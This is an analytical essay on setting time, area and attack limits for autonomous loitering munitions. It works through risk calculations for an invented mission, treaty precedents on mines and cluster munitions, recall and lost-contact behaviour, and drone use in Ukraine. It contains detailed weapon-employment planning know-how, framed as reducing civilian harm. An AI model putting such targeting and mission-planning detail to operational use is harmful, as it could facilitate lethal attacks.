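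None of these games tested a strike that arrived after a ceasefire, so the idea that an enemy would treat one as deliberate is conjecture. That risk is probably highest if many munitions strike at once, because 38 attacks in an hour look much less like an accident than one does. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that another game, about accidents between uncrewed systems, led its organisers to recommend that the United States and its allies adopt safety protocols for drones even if China refuses to.

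### The comparison with shells and ballistic missiles

Nobody can recall a shell, and a launch crew generally cannot divert a ballistic missile once its engines have burned out. A defender of autonomous munitions can fairly ask why a munition without a radio link should be treated differently.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Who or what chooses the target | Attacks per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | about a minute | a person chooses the aim point | one |
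| Intercontinental ballistic missile | about half an hour | people choose fixed places | one or several |
| HARM, an anti-radar missile | about 4.5 minutes | a person chooses a known or likely radar | one |
| Harpy | more than 2.5 hours | the munition finds a radar in a wide area | one |
| Scharre's hypothetical radar-hunting drone | 8 to 24 hours | the drone finds radars in a wide area | several |

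The defender has a good case on flight time alone, because the invented munition reaches its search area in nine minutes, much sooner than an intercontinental missile reaches its target. The missile can also do far more harm. But states consider it important that the missile cannot be recalled, which is partly why nuclear powers generally reserve the decision to launch for their most senior leaders.

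The weapons differ more clearly in the choice of target. To protect friendly troops from a shell or ballistic missile, a commander has to keep them away from the area around one aim point. With the invented munition, the commander would have to keep them out of 100 square kilometres.

The number of attacks matters too. Suppose six guns each fire four shells a minute, and each shell flies for a minute. If an observer reports that the shells are hitting the wrong place, 24 are still in the air when the guns stop, and they cannot be recalled. That is about half as many as the 50 munitions, so artillery can also do a lot of damage before a correction takes effect. But those 24 shells all land around the same place within a minute, while the munitions may go on attacking for an hour in 50 different places.

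The two weapons Scharre compares, HARM and Harpy, differ mainly in how long they fly and how wide an area they search. Both attack radars, carry one warhead and could use the same seeker. If that seeker had a flaw that made it mistake civilian radars for military ones, a HARM would endanger only a civilian radar that came into its view during its four-and-a-half-minute flight. A Harpy would have more than 30 times as long to come across one, over a much wider area.

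Scharre concludes that the Harpy has the greater damage potential. A single HARM and a single Harpy have the same worst case, one wrong attack, but the Harpy is more likely to reach it. The worst cases differ when a crew launches several. A HARM crew can wait five minutes for the result of one launch before firing again. A Harpy crew that also waited for each result might have to leave more than two and a half hours between launches.

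The comparison with shells therefore holds for some autonomous munitions. A munition that searches a few hundred square metres for a minute, around a vehicle somebody has just seen, is closer to a HARM than to a Harpy, and its lack of a radio link should worry a commander much less.

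## Setting limits on time, area and number of attacks

Before launch, a commander can limit how long a weapon searches, where it searches, what it may attack and how many times. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2023 report of the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) said states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of engagements and a "defined perimeter". The draft gives no figures or method for finding them, so the mission planner has to work them out.

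### A procedure for one mission

For the invented mission, the commander can do this in eight steps.

1. Fix the last observation. Staff write down when a person last checked each fact the attack depends on, such as what the vehicles are and whether civilians are near them. By the end of planning, the drone footage is 20 minutes old. The commander sends the drone back for a second pass and launches as soon as it reports.
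2. Set a tolerance for error. The commander accepts a 5% chance that something relevant has changed, and a 5% chance of a wrong attack during a search with no true target present.
3. Derive the validity period. With one relevant change every five hours on average, a 5% tolerance gives 15.4 minutes, or about 15.
4. Subtract the flight time. The munition needs 9 minutes to fly 15 km, which leaves about 6 minutes for the search.
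5. Size the search area. In the 6.4 minutes left before rounding, the munition can cover roughly 11 square kilometres. The tolerance for search errors alone would have allowed 51 square kilometres, or about 31 minutes, so the shorter limit governs.
6. Cap the number of attacks. The munition has one warhead, so the cap applies to how many munitions the crew launches.
7. Restrict the target profile to objects that are hard to mistake for anything civilian.
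8. Name the people who may renew the authorisation, and the new information they need before they do.

The crew then programs the munition to stop when it reaches the time limit or the edge of its area. The validity period has to cover the strike, so the last attack run must also fit within the six minutes.

A circle of 11 square kilometres has a radius of about 1.9 km. A vehicle driving at 40 km/h from the centre leaves it in less than three minutes, so the munition will probably not find the vehicles if they have moved off. The commander should accept this, because the limits assume that the scene still looks as it did on the drone's second pass. If the scene has changed, the best result is that the munition finds nothing and disarms.

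The result is sensitive to the estimated rate of change. If relevant changes happen every two and a half hours instead of every five, the validity period falls to 7.7 minutes and the authorisation expires before the munition arrives. If they happen every ten hours, the munition has nearly 22 minutes to search. Staff who are unsure of the rate should therefore use the highest plausible rate to calculate the limit.

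The tolerance is a judgement about how much risk of harm the target justifies, and no formula can supply it. A commander who allows 5% for changes and another 5% for search errors may be accepting a total risk of almost 10%. To keep the combined risk within 5%, the commander would have to cut the search to about 4 minutes and 7 square kilometres. These limits are rather cautious, because a change on the ground does not always lead to a wrong attack.

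With more munitions, the total risk reaches the tolerance sooner. If ten munitions go to ten separate places and each has a 5% chance of meeting a relevant change, the chance of at least one such change is 40%. Holding the whole operation to 5% would leave each munition a validity period of about 90 seconds, which is too short for any of them to arrive from 15 km away.

### What a closer launch or a fresh look changes

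The table applies the same two tolerances to other versions of the mission. The last column gives the risk of a wrong attack if the military vehicles have gone.

| Version | Flight | Time left to search | Area (square km) | Wrong attack if no target is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation at launch, 15 km away | 9 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 11 | 1.1% |
| Observation at launch, 5 km away | 3 minutes | 12.4 minutes | 21 | 2.0% |
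| Observation at launch, 25 km away | 15 minutes | 0.4 minutes | less than 1 | 0.1% |
| Observation 5 minutes before launch, 15 km away | 9 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 2 | 0.2% |
| Fresh observation on arrival, 15 km away | 9 minutes | 15.4 minutes | 26 | 2.5% |

Moving the launch point 10 km closer nearly doubles the search time but brings the crew nearer the enemy. Five minutes of paperwork between the drone's report and the launch cuts the search time by more than three-quarters. An army that wants longer searches may therefore gain more from a faster approval process than from a munition with more fuel.

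A faster munition can search a larger area before its authorisation expires, because it arrives sooner and covers more ground each minute. At 200 km/h, the invented munition would have nearly 11 minutes left on arrival and could search 36 square kilometres. If no target were present, its risk of a wrong attack would be 3.6%, more than three times as high as at 100 km/h, even though its authorisation would expire at the same moment. A time limit alone would not prevent this increase, which is a good reason to limit the area as well.

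The fresh observation on arrival allows the longest search, but only if someone can send it to the munition. If the crew cannot reach the munition once it has dropped behind the ridge, the limits must be based on what people knew while the link still worked.

### How many attacks, and on what

The number of attacks should be based on what people saw. Suppose the drone filmed four military vehicles. A planner who knows that each munition recognises its target only 80% of the time may want to launch six. But if the first four destroy all four vehicles, the other two will search an area with no true target left in it, which is when a wrong attack is most likely. Munitions that cannot communicate with each other cannot signal that the targets have been destroyed. The commander can launch four and look again before sending more.

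For a drone that carries several missiles, a limit of one attack per observation is a sensible starting point, because the first explosion makes the observation outdated. A higher limit makes sense when the targets are far enough apart that an attack on one does not disturb the others, as with warships spread over open sea.

Restricting the target profile can allow a longer time limit. In the invented mission, the rate of one relevant change every five hours could consist of a vehicle leaving every ten hours and civilians arriving every ten hours. If the munition attacks only tanks, a departure matters much less, because almost anything else that matches the profile will be another tank. The commander can then reasonably count only civilian arrivals, which doubles the validity period to 31 minutes. This leaves 22 minutes to search after the flight and allows an area of 36 square kilometres.

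This is the practical case for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Diplomats have gradually dropped this restriction. Minor and Moyes (2025), in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, found it in the November 2024 draft. By December 2025 the draft referred only to "military objects", which could arguably include a lorry borrowed by soldiers. In August 2026 the ICRC objected that the latest version contained no such restriction and asked the Group to restore it.

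The restriction has a military disadvantage, which probably explains some of the resistance to it. Armies rely on ordinary lorries, and a munition limited to tanks cannot attack a convoy of fuel trucks. To attack the convoy, the commander would have to use a weapon that a person guides to the target.

Even when a weapon is limited to targets that are military by nature, its sensor may confuse them with protected vehicles. Several armies use ambulances built on the hull of the M113, an armoured personnel carrier. A red cross marks these ambulances as protected, but a radar seeker cannot detect the cross. Staff need to check whether any protected vehicle shares the shape or signal of the chosen target type. If one does, they should choose a narrower type or keep the search away from places where that vehicle operates.

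### Who may renew the authorisation

When the validity period runs out, a person may extend it. The extension is a new authorisation and needs the same kind of information as the first, so someone has to look at the target area again and check the facts that could have changed. A message that the munition has 60% of its fuel left and is working normally contains no information about the target area. The munition's own camera can provide the new observation if a person sees the picture, but not if only the software has assessed it.

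The munition should not be able to extend its own search. The December 2025 draft would require states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. An extra hour of search is significant when the original limit was six minutes. The search should also not be renewed just because the operator sends no message, since a broken radio would then keep the weapon active.

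Only the commander who gave the authorisation, or a deputy who can see the same information and knows where friendly troops are, should be able to renew it. A crew member should be free to shorten the search without asking, but not to lengthen it, because a needless stop usually means one missed attack, while a careless extension may get people killed.

An incident in Iraq shows the risk of letting one clearance cover several attacks. On 23 March 2003, near Nasiriyah, an American air controller cleared two A-10 aircraft to attack vehicles north of a canal. He could not see the area and believed that no Marines had gone that far, but a company of Marines had already crossed the canal. The aircraft attacked repeatedly under the same clearance. Eighteen Marines died in the fighting there, and investigators could not establish whether Iraqi or American fire had killed ten of them. They also found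 that the controller had not asked his battalion commander for the approval that this kind of clearance required. Checking the Marines' position again between attacks might have stopped the later ones.

When somebody checks the target again and renews the time limit, the risk that the situation there has changed starts again from zero, but the risk of mistaking a lookalike for the target keeps growing with each additional square kilometre searched. With the invented figures, the munition reaches the 5% tolerance for search errors after 51 square kilometres in total, however often somebody confirms that the military vehicles are still there. To extend the search beyond that, the person renewing the authorisation would need evidence about the new ground too, such as drone footage showing that it contains no farm vehicles.

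### Time limits for mines and bomblets

States have set time limits on unattended weapons before, first in the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had kept sinking boats after the fighting ended, and China told the conference that five or six hundred of its people had died.

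A time limit on a drifting mine also limits the area it can endanger. In a 2-knot current, the mine travels 2 nautical miles in an hour and 48 in a day. The one-hour rule therefore keeps the danger close to where someone chose to lay the mine.

The time limit in the Hague rule starts when control ends. That works for a sailor who watches the water until then, but it allows too much time for a weapon whose users last saw the target earlier. If the crew of the invented munition lost contact with it 5 minutes after launch, a Hague-style rule would let it search until 65 minutes after launch, more than four times the validity period.

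Hague Convention VIII of 1907 set no fixed time limit for anchored mines. It required them to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and states promised to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, no doubt partly because it binds its parties only if every country fighting has joined. It also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's noise or magnetism. Even so, the article finds that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

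The safety mechanisms are sometimes missing or fail to work. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, mines drifted across the Black Sea to Turkey and Romania, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. The mine that hit the minesweeper was still live when the Hague rules would have required it to be harmless, whether it had broken its anchor cable or someone had set it adrift.

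The 1996 rules on landmines are more exact, because they limit how many mines may fail. *Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires mines to "strictly comply" with a technical annex. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs down. After 120 days, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work.

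Out of 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may therefore remain after a month and one after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most one case in a hundred. Limits on failure rates are a useful model for autonomous weapons because testers can measure those rates. The 30-day period is a poor model because it is about 2,800 times the validity period of the invented mission, and civilians can walk into a minefield on the first day.

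The Protocol's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser but in one respect better. It calls for a mechanism, as far as feasible, that stops the mine from working once it no longer serves the military purpose it was placed for. A mine that blocks a road during a retreat would have to stop working soon after the retreat. The rule is weak, however, in that the user decides when the purpose has ended.

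Field experience suggests that failure rates from tests can be far too low. American forces scattered nearly 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000, which implies about 12 failures. GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found almost 2,000 that had not destroyed themselves. Many of these were probably not live, because their batteries had run down or they had never armed. The 2,000 found are under 2% of the 118,000 scattered, which is within the Protocol's 10% limit, though other sectors presumably contained more.

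The M85, an Israeli cluster munition bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, failed about 1% of the time in tests. But in southern Lebanon in 2006, researchers who examined strike sites found that roughly 10% had failed.

In the invented mission, a failed timer can add more risk of a wrong attack than the search it was supposed to end. Suppose the munition carries fuel for six hours, and traffic keeps bringing new lookalikes into its area. If no true target is present and the timer fails, the munition has about a 45% chance of making a wrong attack before its fuel runs out. If one timer in ten fails, this adds about 4.5 percentage points to the risk on each launch, compared with 1.1% for the permitted search. If one in a hundred fails, it adds less than half a point.

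The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions takes another approach to weapons that search. It bans most cluster munitions but excludes some whose submunitions, the smaller weapons they release, use sensors. According to the text that GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009) reprints as an annex, an excluded munition must meet five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg
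- each submunition can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The convention sets no time limit and no permitted failure rate for these mechanisms. In practice the search is very short, because the submunitions look for a target while they fall. BONUS, a Franco-Swedish artillery shell, releases two of them. The maker says each can search up to 32,000 square metres, which is less than a three-hundredth of the area in the invented mission.

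With the invented error rates, one such submunition would have a 0.003% chance of a wrong attack in open country and a 6% chance in a town with 100 lookalikes per square kilometre. A small area that makes the weapon safe in open country may therefore not be enough in a town. The convention's five conditions apply only to the munition itself, and the general law governs where it may be used. An army could therefore meet all five conditions and still use the munition somewhere unsuitable.

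### Boxes on a map and boxes in a missile

Armies already divide the ground into areas with different rules for attack. In American doctrine, a kill box is an area in which aircraft may attack targets on the ground without further coordination with the commander who set it up. In the 1991 Gulf War, these boxes were 30 miles on each side. The modern grid has cells of 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude, which staff can split into cells of 5 by 5 minutes. Near Baghdad, the smallest cells measure about 9 by 8 km, or 72 square km.

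The invented munition would need 43 minutes to search even this smallest cell, which is seven times its time limit and more than the 31 minutes that the tolerance for search errors would allow. A commander who copied an open kill box into the munition would be using limits meant mainly to keep aircraft and ground forces out of each other's way. Pilots inside a kill box must still identify each target and follow their rules of engagement, while a munition has only its target profile.

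Nobody may fire into a no-fire area, or let the effects of fire reach it, unless the headquarters that set it up approves or troops inside need to defend themselves. Staff may draw one around a hospital or a refugee camp. Because the rule covers effects, a searching weapon's search area has to stop short of the line by at least the danger radius of the warhead. Otherwise, a munition that attacks a lorry just outside the line may still send fragments into the hospital.

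A crew can program Brimstone, a British missile that entered service in 2005, to search for targets only within a set area. According to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), the crew can set a target position, the distances at which the missile starts and stops searching, the distance at which it destroys itself, and a mode of attack. Army Technology notes that a crew can limit collateral damage by preventing the missile from searching until it has passed a given point. The missile can therefore fly over friendly troops or a village without searching for targets there.

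CSIS puts the original missile's range at 8 to 20 km and says it flies faster than sound, so even a flight at full range takes less than a minute. The distance limits therefore also keep the flight short, which they would not do for a munition that circles.

The mode of attack determines how targets are divided among several missiles. Against a column of vehicles, a crew can fire three or six missiles and assign each to a different vehicle by its place in the sequence. In area mode, three to twelve missiles each have their own search area. This gives a planner a firm cap on the number of attacks, but the cap only works if the column still consists of the same vehicles. If a civilian lorry that matches the target profile has joined the column, the missile will count it as a target.

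Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the RAF's trials, but with so few firings the true miss rate could still be as high as about 20%. The hit rate also doesn't show how the missile would treat a civilian vehicle inside the box, or how often it would attack something outside. CSIS gives a hit rate of over 98% for the 2011 Libyan campaign, but by then the RAF also had a version with a laser seeker, which lets a person mark the target. The RAF had wanted that version partly because its rules in Afghanistan required a person to guide the attack, so a tight box and a flight of under a minute were evidently not enough there.

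### How limits fail

A weapon can keep to a set area only as accurately as it can locate itself. Many weapons rely on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam by drowning out the signal or spoof by sending a false one. In late 2024, Ukrainian interference helped to send dozens of Russian attack drones off course into Belarus. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that year that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell had at first hit its targets in Ukraine about 70% of the time. Within weeks, he said, Russian interference had cut this to 6%.

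A searching munition with the wrong position looks for targets in the wrong place, which can be worse than a shell missing and exploding elsewhere. Suppose the invented munition's search area is a square of 11 square kilometres, about 3.3 km on each side, and a false signal shifts it sideways by 1 km. Nearly a third of the search then falls outside the permitted area, although the munition would record that it had stayed inside throughout. If the outskirts of a town lie there, with two lookalikes per square kilometre, the risk of a wrong attack with no target present rises from 1.1% to about 13%.

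Planners can leave a margin for this, but a margin quickly uses up a small area. If the munition's position may be wrong by 500 metres, moving every edge inwards by that distance reduces the area from 11 to 5 square kilometres. An error of 1 kilometre leaves less than 2 square kilometres. Designers can also have the munition compare the satellite signal with its own motion sensors and hold fire when the two conflict. Motion sensors drift over time, so this check works better on a short flight than after several hours of circling.

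A simpler failure is to set the search time to the weapon's maximum endurance. This is convenient and wastes no fuel, but battery capacity has nothing to do with how long the information about a street stays true. At the invented rate of change, there is a 39% chance that something relevant has changed after two and a half hours, and a 70% chance after six. If the manufacturer then fits a better battery, the permitted period grows although nothing about the street has changed. Temperature and load also affect how long a battery lasts, so it is a reasonable back-up for a timer but a poor substitute.

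Minor and Moyes support limits on targets, time, area and scale, but point out that the November 2024 UN draft did not clearly require users to understand the weapon and its likely effects in the place where they use it. A commander could copy a six-minute limit from a previous mission and comply with it without knowing what it is meant to prevent, even though six minutes may be too long on a market day.

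An empty area may not stay empty. During the Vietnam War, American forces told villagers to leave certain areas and then declared them free-fire zones. Troops could fire there with little further clearance, on the assumption that anyone remaining was an enemy. But many villagers had stayed and others came back to their fields, so the assumption was false even though the boundary on the map was still accurate.

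Staff who rely on an area being empty need to know how often people enter it, as well as whether anyone is there now. If one civilian car an hour drives into the 11 square kilometres of the invented mission, the chance that at least one arrives between the drone's second pass and the end of the search is about 23%, far above the 5% tolerance, even though the drone saw nobody. A larger area usually has more roads leading into it, so more cars tend to enter it each hour. Having soldiers watch the only road in and report any car before the launch may do more to make the limit safe than cutting another minute from the search.

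## Recalling a weapon, and what it does when contact is lost

Limits a commander sets before launch cover only what the commander could foresee. If a car drives into the search area after launch, soldiers watching the road can still prevent harm if someone can contact the munition in time. The legal duty to cancel an attack has practical effect only while such contact is possible.

### Four steps before the strike

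Recall takes four steps. Someone notices that a fact the authorisation relied on has changed, someone with the authority decides to stop the attack, the crew sends the command, and the munition receives it and carries it out. Recall works only if the four steps together take less time than the munition needs to reach its target.

In the invented mission, suppose that noticing takes 40 seconds, deciding takes a minute, and sending and obeying take 10 seconds each, which makes 2 minutes. The delay is 15.4 minutes and the link works 60% of the time. A change in the last 2 minutes comes too late. If a change is equally likely at any moment, 87% of changes come early enough, and the command gets through in 60% of those cases. As a formula,

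share of changes caught = q × (t − s) / t

where q is the chance that the link works, t is the delay and s is the time the four steps take. If s is longer than t, recall catches nothing. Here it catches about 52% of changes, which cuts the 5% risk of striking after a relevant change to about 2.4%.

This assumes that someone watches the target area throughout and notices every relevant change. In the mission as planned so far, nobody does, because the reconnaissance drone leaves before the munition arrives. The risk would therefore stay at 5% even with a perfect link.

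| Version of the mission | Changes caught | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps take 2 minutes, link works 60% of the time | 52% | 2.4% |
| Steps take 1 minute | 56% | 2.2% |
| Steps take 10 minutes | 21% | 3.9% |
| Link works 90% of the time | 78% | 1.1% |
| Watchers notice only half the changes | 26% | 3.7% |
| Link works perfectly for 5 minutes, then fails for good | 19% | 4.0% |
| Nobody watches | 0% | 5.0% |

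In this mission, a better link helps more than a faster decision, except when little time is left, when a faster decision helps more. With a delay of 3 minutes, recall catches 20% of changes. Raising the reliability of the link to 90% increases that to 30%, while halving the time for the four steps increases it to 40%.

The 60% figure also doesn't show whether links fail separately or together. If a crew has 50 munitions in the air and their links fail independently, it can reach about 30 of them. If the links fail only when one source of interference blocks them all, there is a 40% chance that the crew can reach none. Recall is most valuable when all the munitions share a fault or a ceasefire has begun, so a crew needs to know how likely it is to lose all its links at once.

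### Seconds to react at Grdelica

A person who watches the target through the weapon's camera can complete the steps much faster, but may have far less time. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The person controlling the bomb saw movement only at the last instant, too late to turn it away. At least ten people died, according to a committee's review for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

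NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the pilot was concentrating on the aim point on a screen about 5 inches wide and had less than a second left when he noticed the train. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the prosecutor a technical report, argued that the crew had considerably longer. The committee thought the time was probably less than 7 or 8 seconds even on Wenz's estimate.

In criticism reprinted in the ICRC's casebook, Amnesty International cited a newspaper report that NATO had shown the cockpit video at three times its real speed. This made the train seem to approach extremely fast. A NATO spokesman said staff sped up the tapes because analysts had so many to review.

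As a rough comparison, the American crew that steered a weapon away from a church steeple that same month took about 9 seconds to recognise the mistake and act on it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the crew at Grdelica had very little time, even by the longer estimate. An earlier warning would have helped more than quicker reactions. A train at 60 km/h takes 5 minutes to cover 5 km, so an observer that far up the line could have warned the crew before it released the bomb.

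The second bomb is harder to excuse, because this time the pilot could have prevented the harm by not releasing it. According to Clark, the pilot realised that he had hit the train but believed he still had to destroy the bridge. He circled back and aimed at the other end. Smoke and cloud hid the bridge, the train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit the train too.

The committee disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident. Amnesty thought Clark's explanation suggested that the pilot understood his mission as destroying the bridge regardless of civilian deaths. If so, the decision was at fault, and a clearer picture or a faster link would not have corrected it. Commanders can reduce this danger by telling crews before launch which changes require them to stop.

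### Who can notice the change

Some changes are visible to a sensor, some only to a person at the scene, and some only to people far from it.

| Change | Who may detect it | Needs a link to stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen vehicle leaves | perhaps the munition, or an observer | not if the munition detects it |
| Civilians arrive | an observer | usually |
| Soldiers surrender | an observer close enough to recognise it | yes |
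| Friendly troops advance early | the troops and their headquarters | yes |
| A building's use changes | intelligence staff, or someone inside | yes |
| A ceasefire begins | headquarters | yes, unless the crew programmed the time |

Even in the first row, the munition can stop by itself only if its crew sent it to one particular vehicle. If it is searching for any vehicle of a certain type, it won't stop just because one leaves.

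The time recall takes also differs from row to row. A drone crew that sees civilians arrive may be sitting next to the people who control the munition. News of a ceasefire has to pass through several headquarters, and if that takes 10 minutes, recall happens in time for only a fifth of such changes in the invented mission. Letting an observer send the stop command directly would save time but cause some needless stops.

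A communication link to a weapon can't prevent a mistaken strike if nobody notices the error. To save the school in Minab that missiles hit in 2026, someone would have had to discover, while the missiles were in flight, a mistake that had apparently been in US records for years.

### Harop and Tomahawk

Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, depends heavily on its operator. Its maker, IAI, says in the brochure *HAROP* (2025) that it can search a designated area for nine hours "without prior intelligence", while people supervise it remotely and can abort the attack. IAI advertises the abort function as a way to avoid collateral damage.

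If a crew launches a Harop without knowing of any particular target, the first person to see the target may be the operator watching through the munition's camera. That can happen seconds before the strike if the link is working, but if the link is lost, the munition may strike a target that no one has seen. The brochure claims immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, but this applies to navigation and does not show that an abort command would get through.

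The US Navy can redirect its current Tomahawk missile in flight. *Tomahawk*, a fact sheet from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes a version that entered the fleet in 2004. Controllers can use a two-way satellite link to send it to any of 15 stored targets or to any other coordinates. It can also circle over an area and send back pictures from its camera.

Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk*, which relays a press release from the manufacturer, describes a test in which the missile photographed a target area, sent the picture to fleet headquarters and circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new target. The test shows that this sequence can work over a great distance, but because it was planned, it gives little evidence of how often the sequence would work in a war.

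Redirecting a missile spares its original target but does not end the attack. The 15 stored targets were each observed separately, and some may have changed since the launch. If planners also choose an empty place beforehand, such as a stretch of sea they know is clear of ships, controllers can send the missile there when none of the targets is still valid.

### What to do when contact is lost

The six main lost-contact behaviours suit different circumstances.

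| Lost-contact behaviour | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | a person chose the target and seconds remain | nobody can respond to a change |
| Wait | the break is likely to be short and the ground below is empty | the information ages and the fuel runs low |
| Return | the munition can land safely and has a clear route | an armed munition flies over friendly troops |
| Divert | planners have checked an empty place within reach | a navigation error takes it somewhere else |
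| Disarm | the falling munition would do little harm | explosives remain on the ground |
| Self-destruct | nobody is below or nearby | fragments hit people |

The sharpest conflict is between continuing and disarming. In 1,000 missions like the invented one, the link would fail for the whole flight 400 times. With a 5% chance of a relevant change, the facts would change in 20 of those 400 missions and stay the same in 380. A munition that disarms whenever it loses contact would avoid 20 attacks that should not happen, but it would also miss 380 opportunities to attack as planned.

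Many commanders would refuse that trade, though it looks better if each of the 20 attacks might kill a family and each of the 380 would destroy one lorry. After a longer delay of six hours, the facts will have changed in about 280 of the 400 missions, so disarming avoids about 280 attacks on outdated information and gives up only about 120 others.

Continuing the attack is much easier to defend in the last seconds before impact. If a relevant change happens once every five hours on average, the chance of one in the final 5 seconds is about 0.03%. Changes would be far more frequent on a busy street. If someone walks into the danger area once a minute on average, the chance that someone does so in those 5 seconds is about 8%.

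Waiting preserves the chance of a successful attack only while the authorisation is valid. In the invented mission, the authorisation expires 6.4 minutes after the munition arrives, so the munition must not attack on the old information if its link returns after 10 minutes of circling.

These options can apply at different stages of one flight. The munition could disarm if the link fails on the way to the search area. If the link fails during the search, the munition could circle over empty ground for a minute or two in case contact returns, then disarm. It could continue its attack only if a person had already confirmed the object in front of it and a few seconds remained before impact. In the original mission, the munition loses contact behind a ridge before it reaches its search area, so disarming on the way would end every attack. The crew would have to choose another route, provide a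 radio relay or use a different weapon.

Designers also have to decide what counts as lost contact. A munition that disarms after one missed signal would abandon many attacks over brief interruptions, while one that waits a minute could strike during that minute. Designers can make the munition attack unless it receives a stop command, or attack only while it receives regular permission to continue. Requiring permission is safer when the link breaks, but it lets an enemy stop the attack by blocking the signal.

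### Drones that finish attacks alone in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows why armies often choose to let a weapon continue after contact is lost. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with the operator. More recent accounts describe drones that complete the final approach alone.

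The best-supported practice is "target lock", in which an operator finds a target and marks it in the drone's camera picture, and the drone follows it even if the link breaks. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have this function, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. He said operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because of the way many drones are built.

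One of his examples is Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive or sharp turn can break its connection even if nobody is jamming it. If Hornet aborted its attack whenever it lost contact, its own manoeuvres might therefore end the attack. Zhluktenko said that people are still substantially involved in the systems now in the field.

His account is evidence of use from someone close to the fighting, but not an independent test. Sellers' descriptions are weaker evidence. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes LITAVR, a drone whose guidance Ukraine's defence ministry promotes, and TFL-1, an add-on module that the company The Fourth Law sells for the same purpose. These descriptions don't show how often the products hit the marked object after losing contact, or what else they hit.

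Target lock also differs from searching because a person has seen the object seconds earlier. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes operators guiding a drone to an area, where it then looks for a target by itself. He warns that if a drone flies 200 km alone, an error on the way could make it a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

#### Operation Spiderweb

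In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian pilots attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries parked nearby. The head of Ukraine's security service said each operator had a particular aircraft to attack, according to Online.UA's *The SSU shared new details of the unique special operation "Web*.

Three days after the attack, the Security Service of Ukraine added that some drones had lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to switch to a planned route. Its *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says the warheads activated automatically when the drones approached and made contact with a target. UNIAN's later version says they activated when the drones detected targets. The difference matters because an ordinary fuse can set off a warhead on contact, while detecting a target requires recognition software.

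Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) supports part of this account, reporting that ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists, kept the drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost the signal. It also cites reports that Ukraine had trained software on old aircraft in museums so that drones could hit weak spots, but says the full details were not yet known.

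Independent evidence confirms the damage better than it confirms how the drones carried out the attacks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis illustrated with satellite pictures, found damaged and destroyed aircraft at four bases and reported that a strike on a fifth failed because munitions exploded on the way. Damage to an aircraft does not show whether the drone that hit it still had a communications link. Some drones could plausibly have finished their attacks without one, but the public evidence does not establish how many.

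If they did, continuing was probably a fairly safe choice, because the targets were large military aircraft parked on military airfields and operators had chosen them in advance. The same setting would be much riskier for a drone sent after a lorry in traffic.

#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation into the strike. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software had chosen the exact aim point.

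*Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that investigators could read the drone's software because it was not encrypted. They found stored pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The software could recognise propane tanks, among other things. Ukrainian officials said that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none sent radio signals. Nvidia confirmed that the small computers in photographs of recovered drones were its products.

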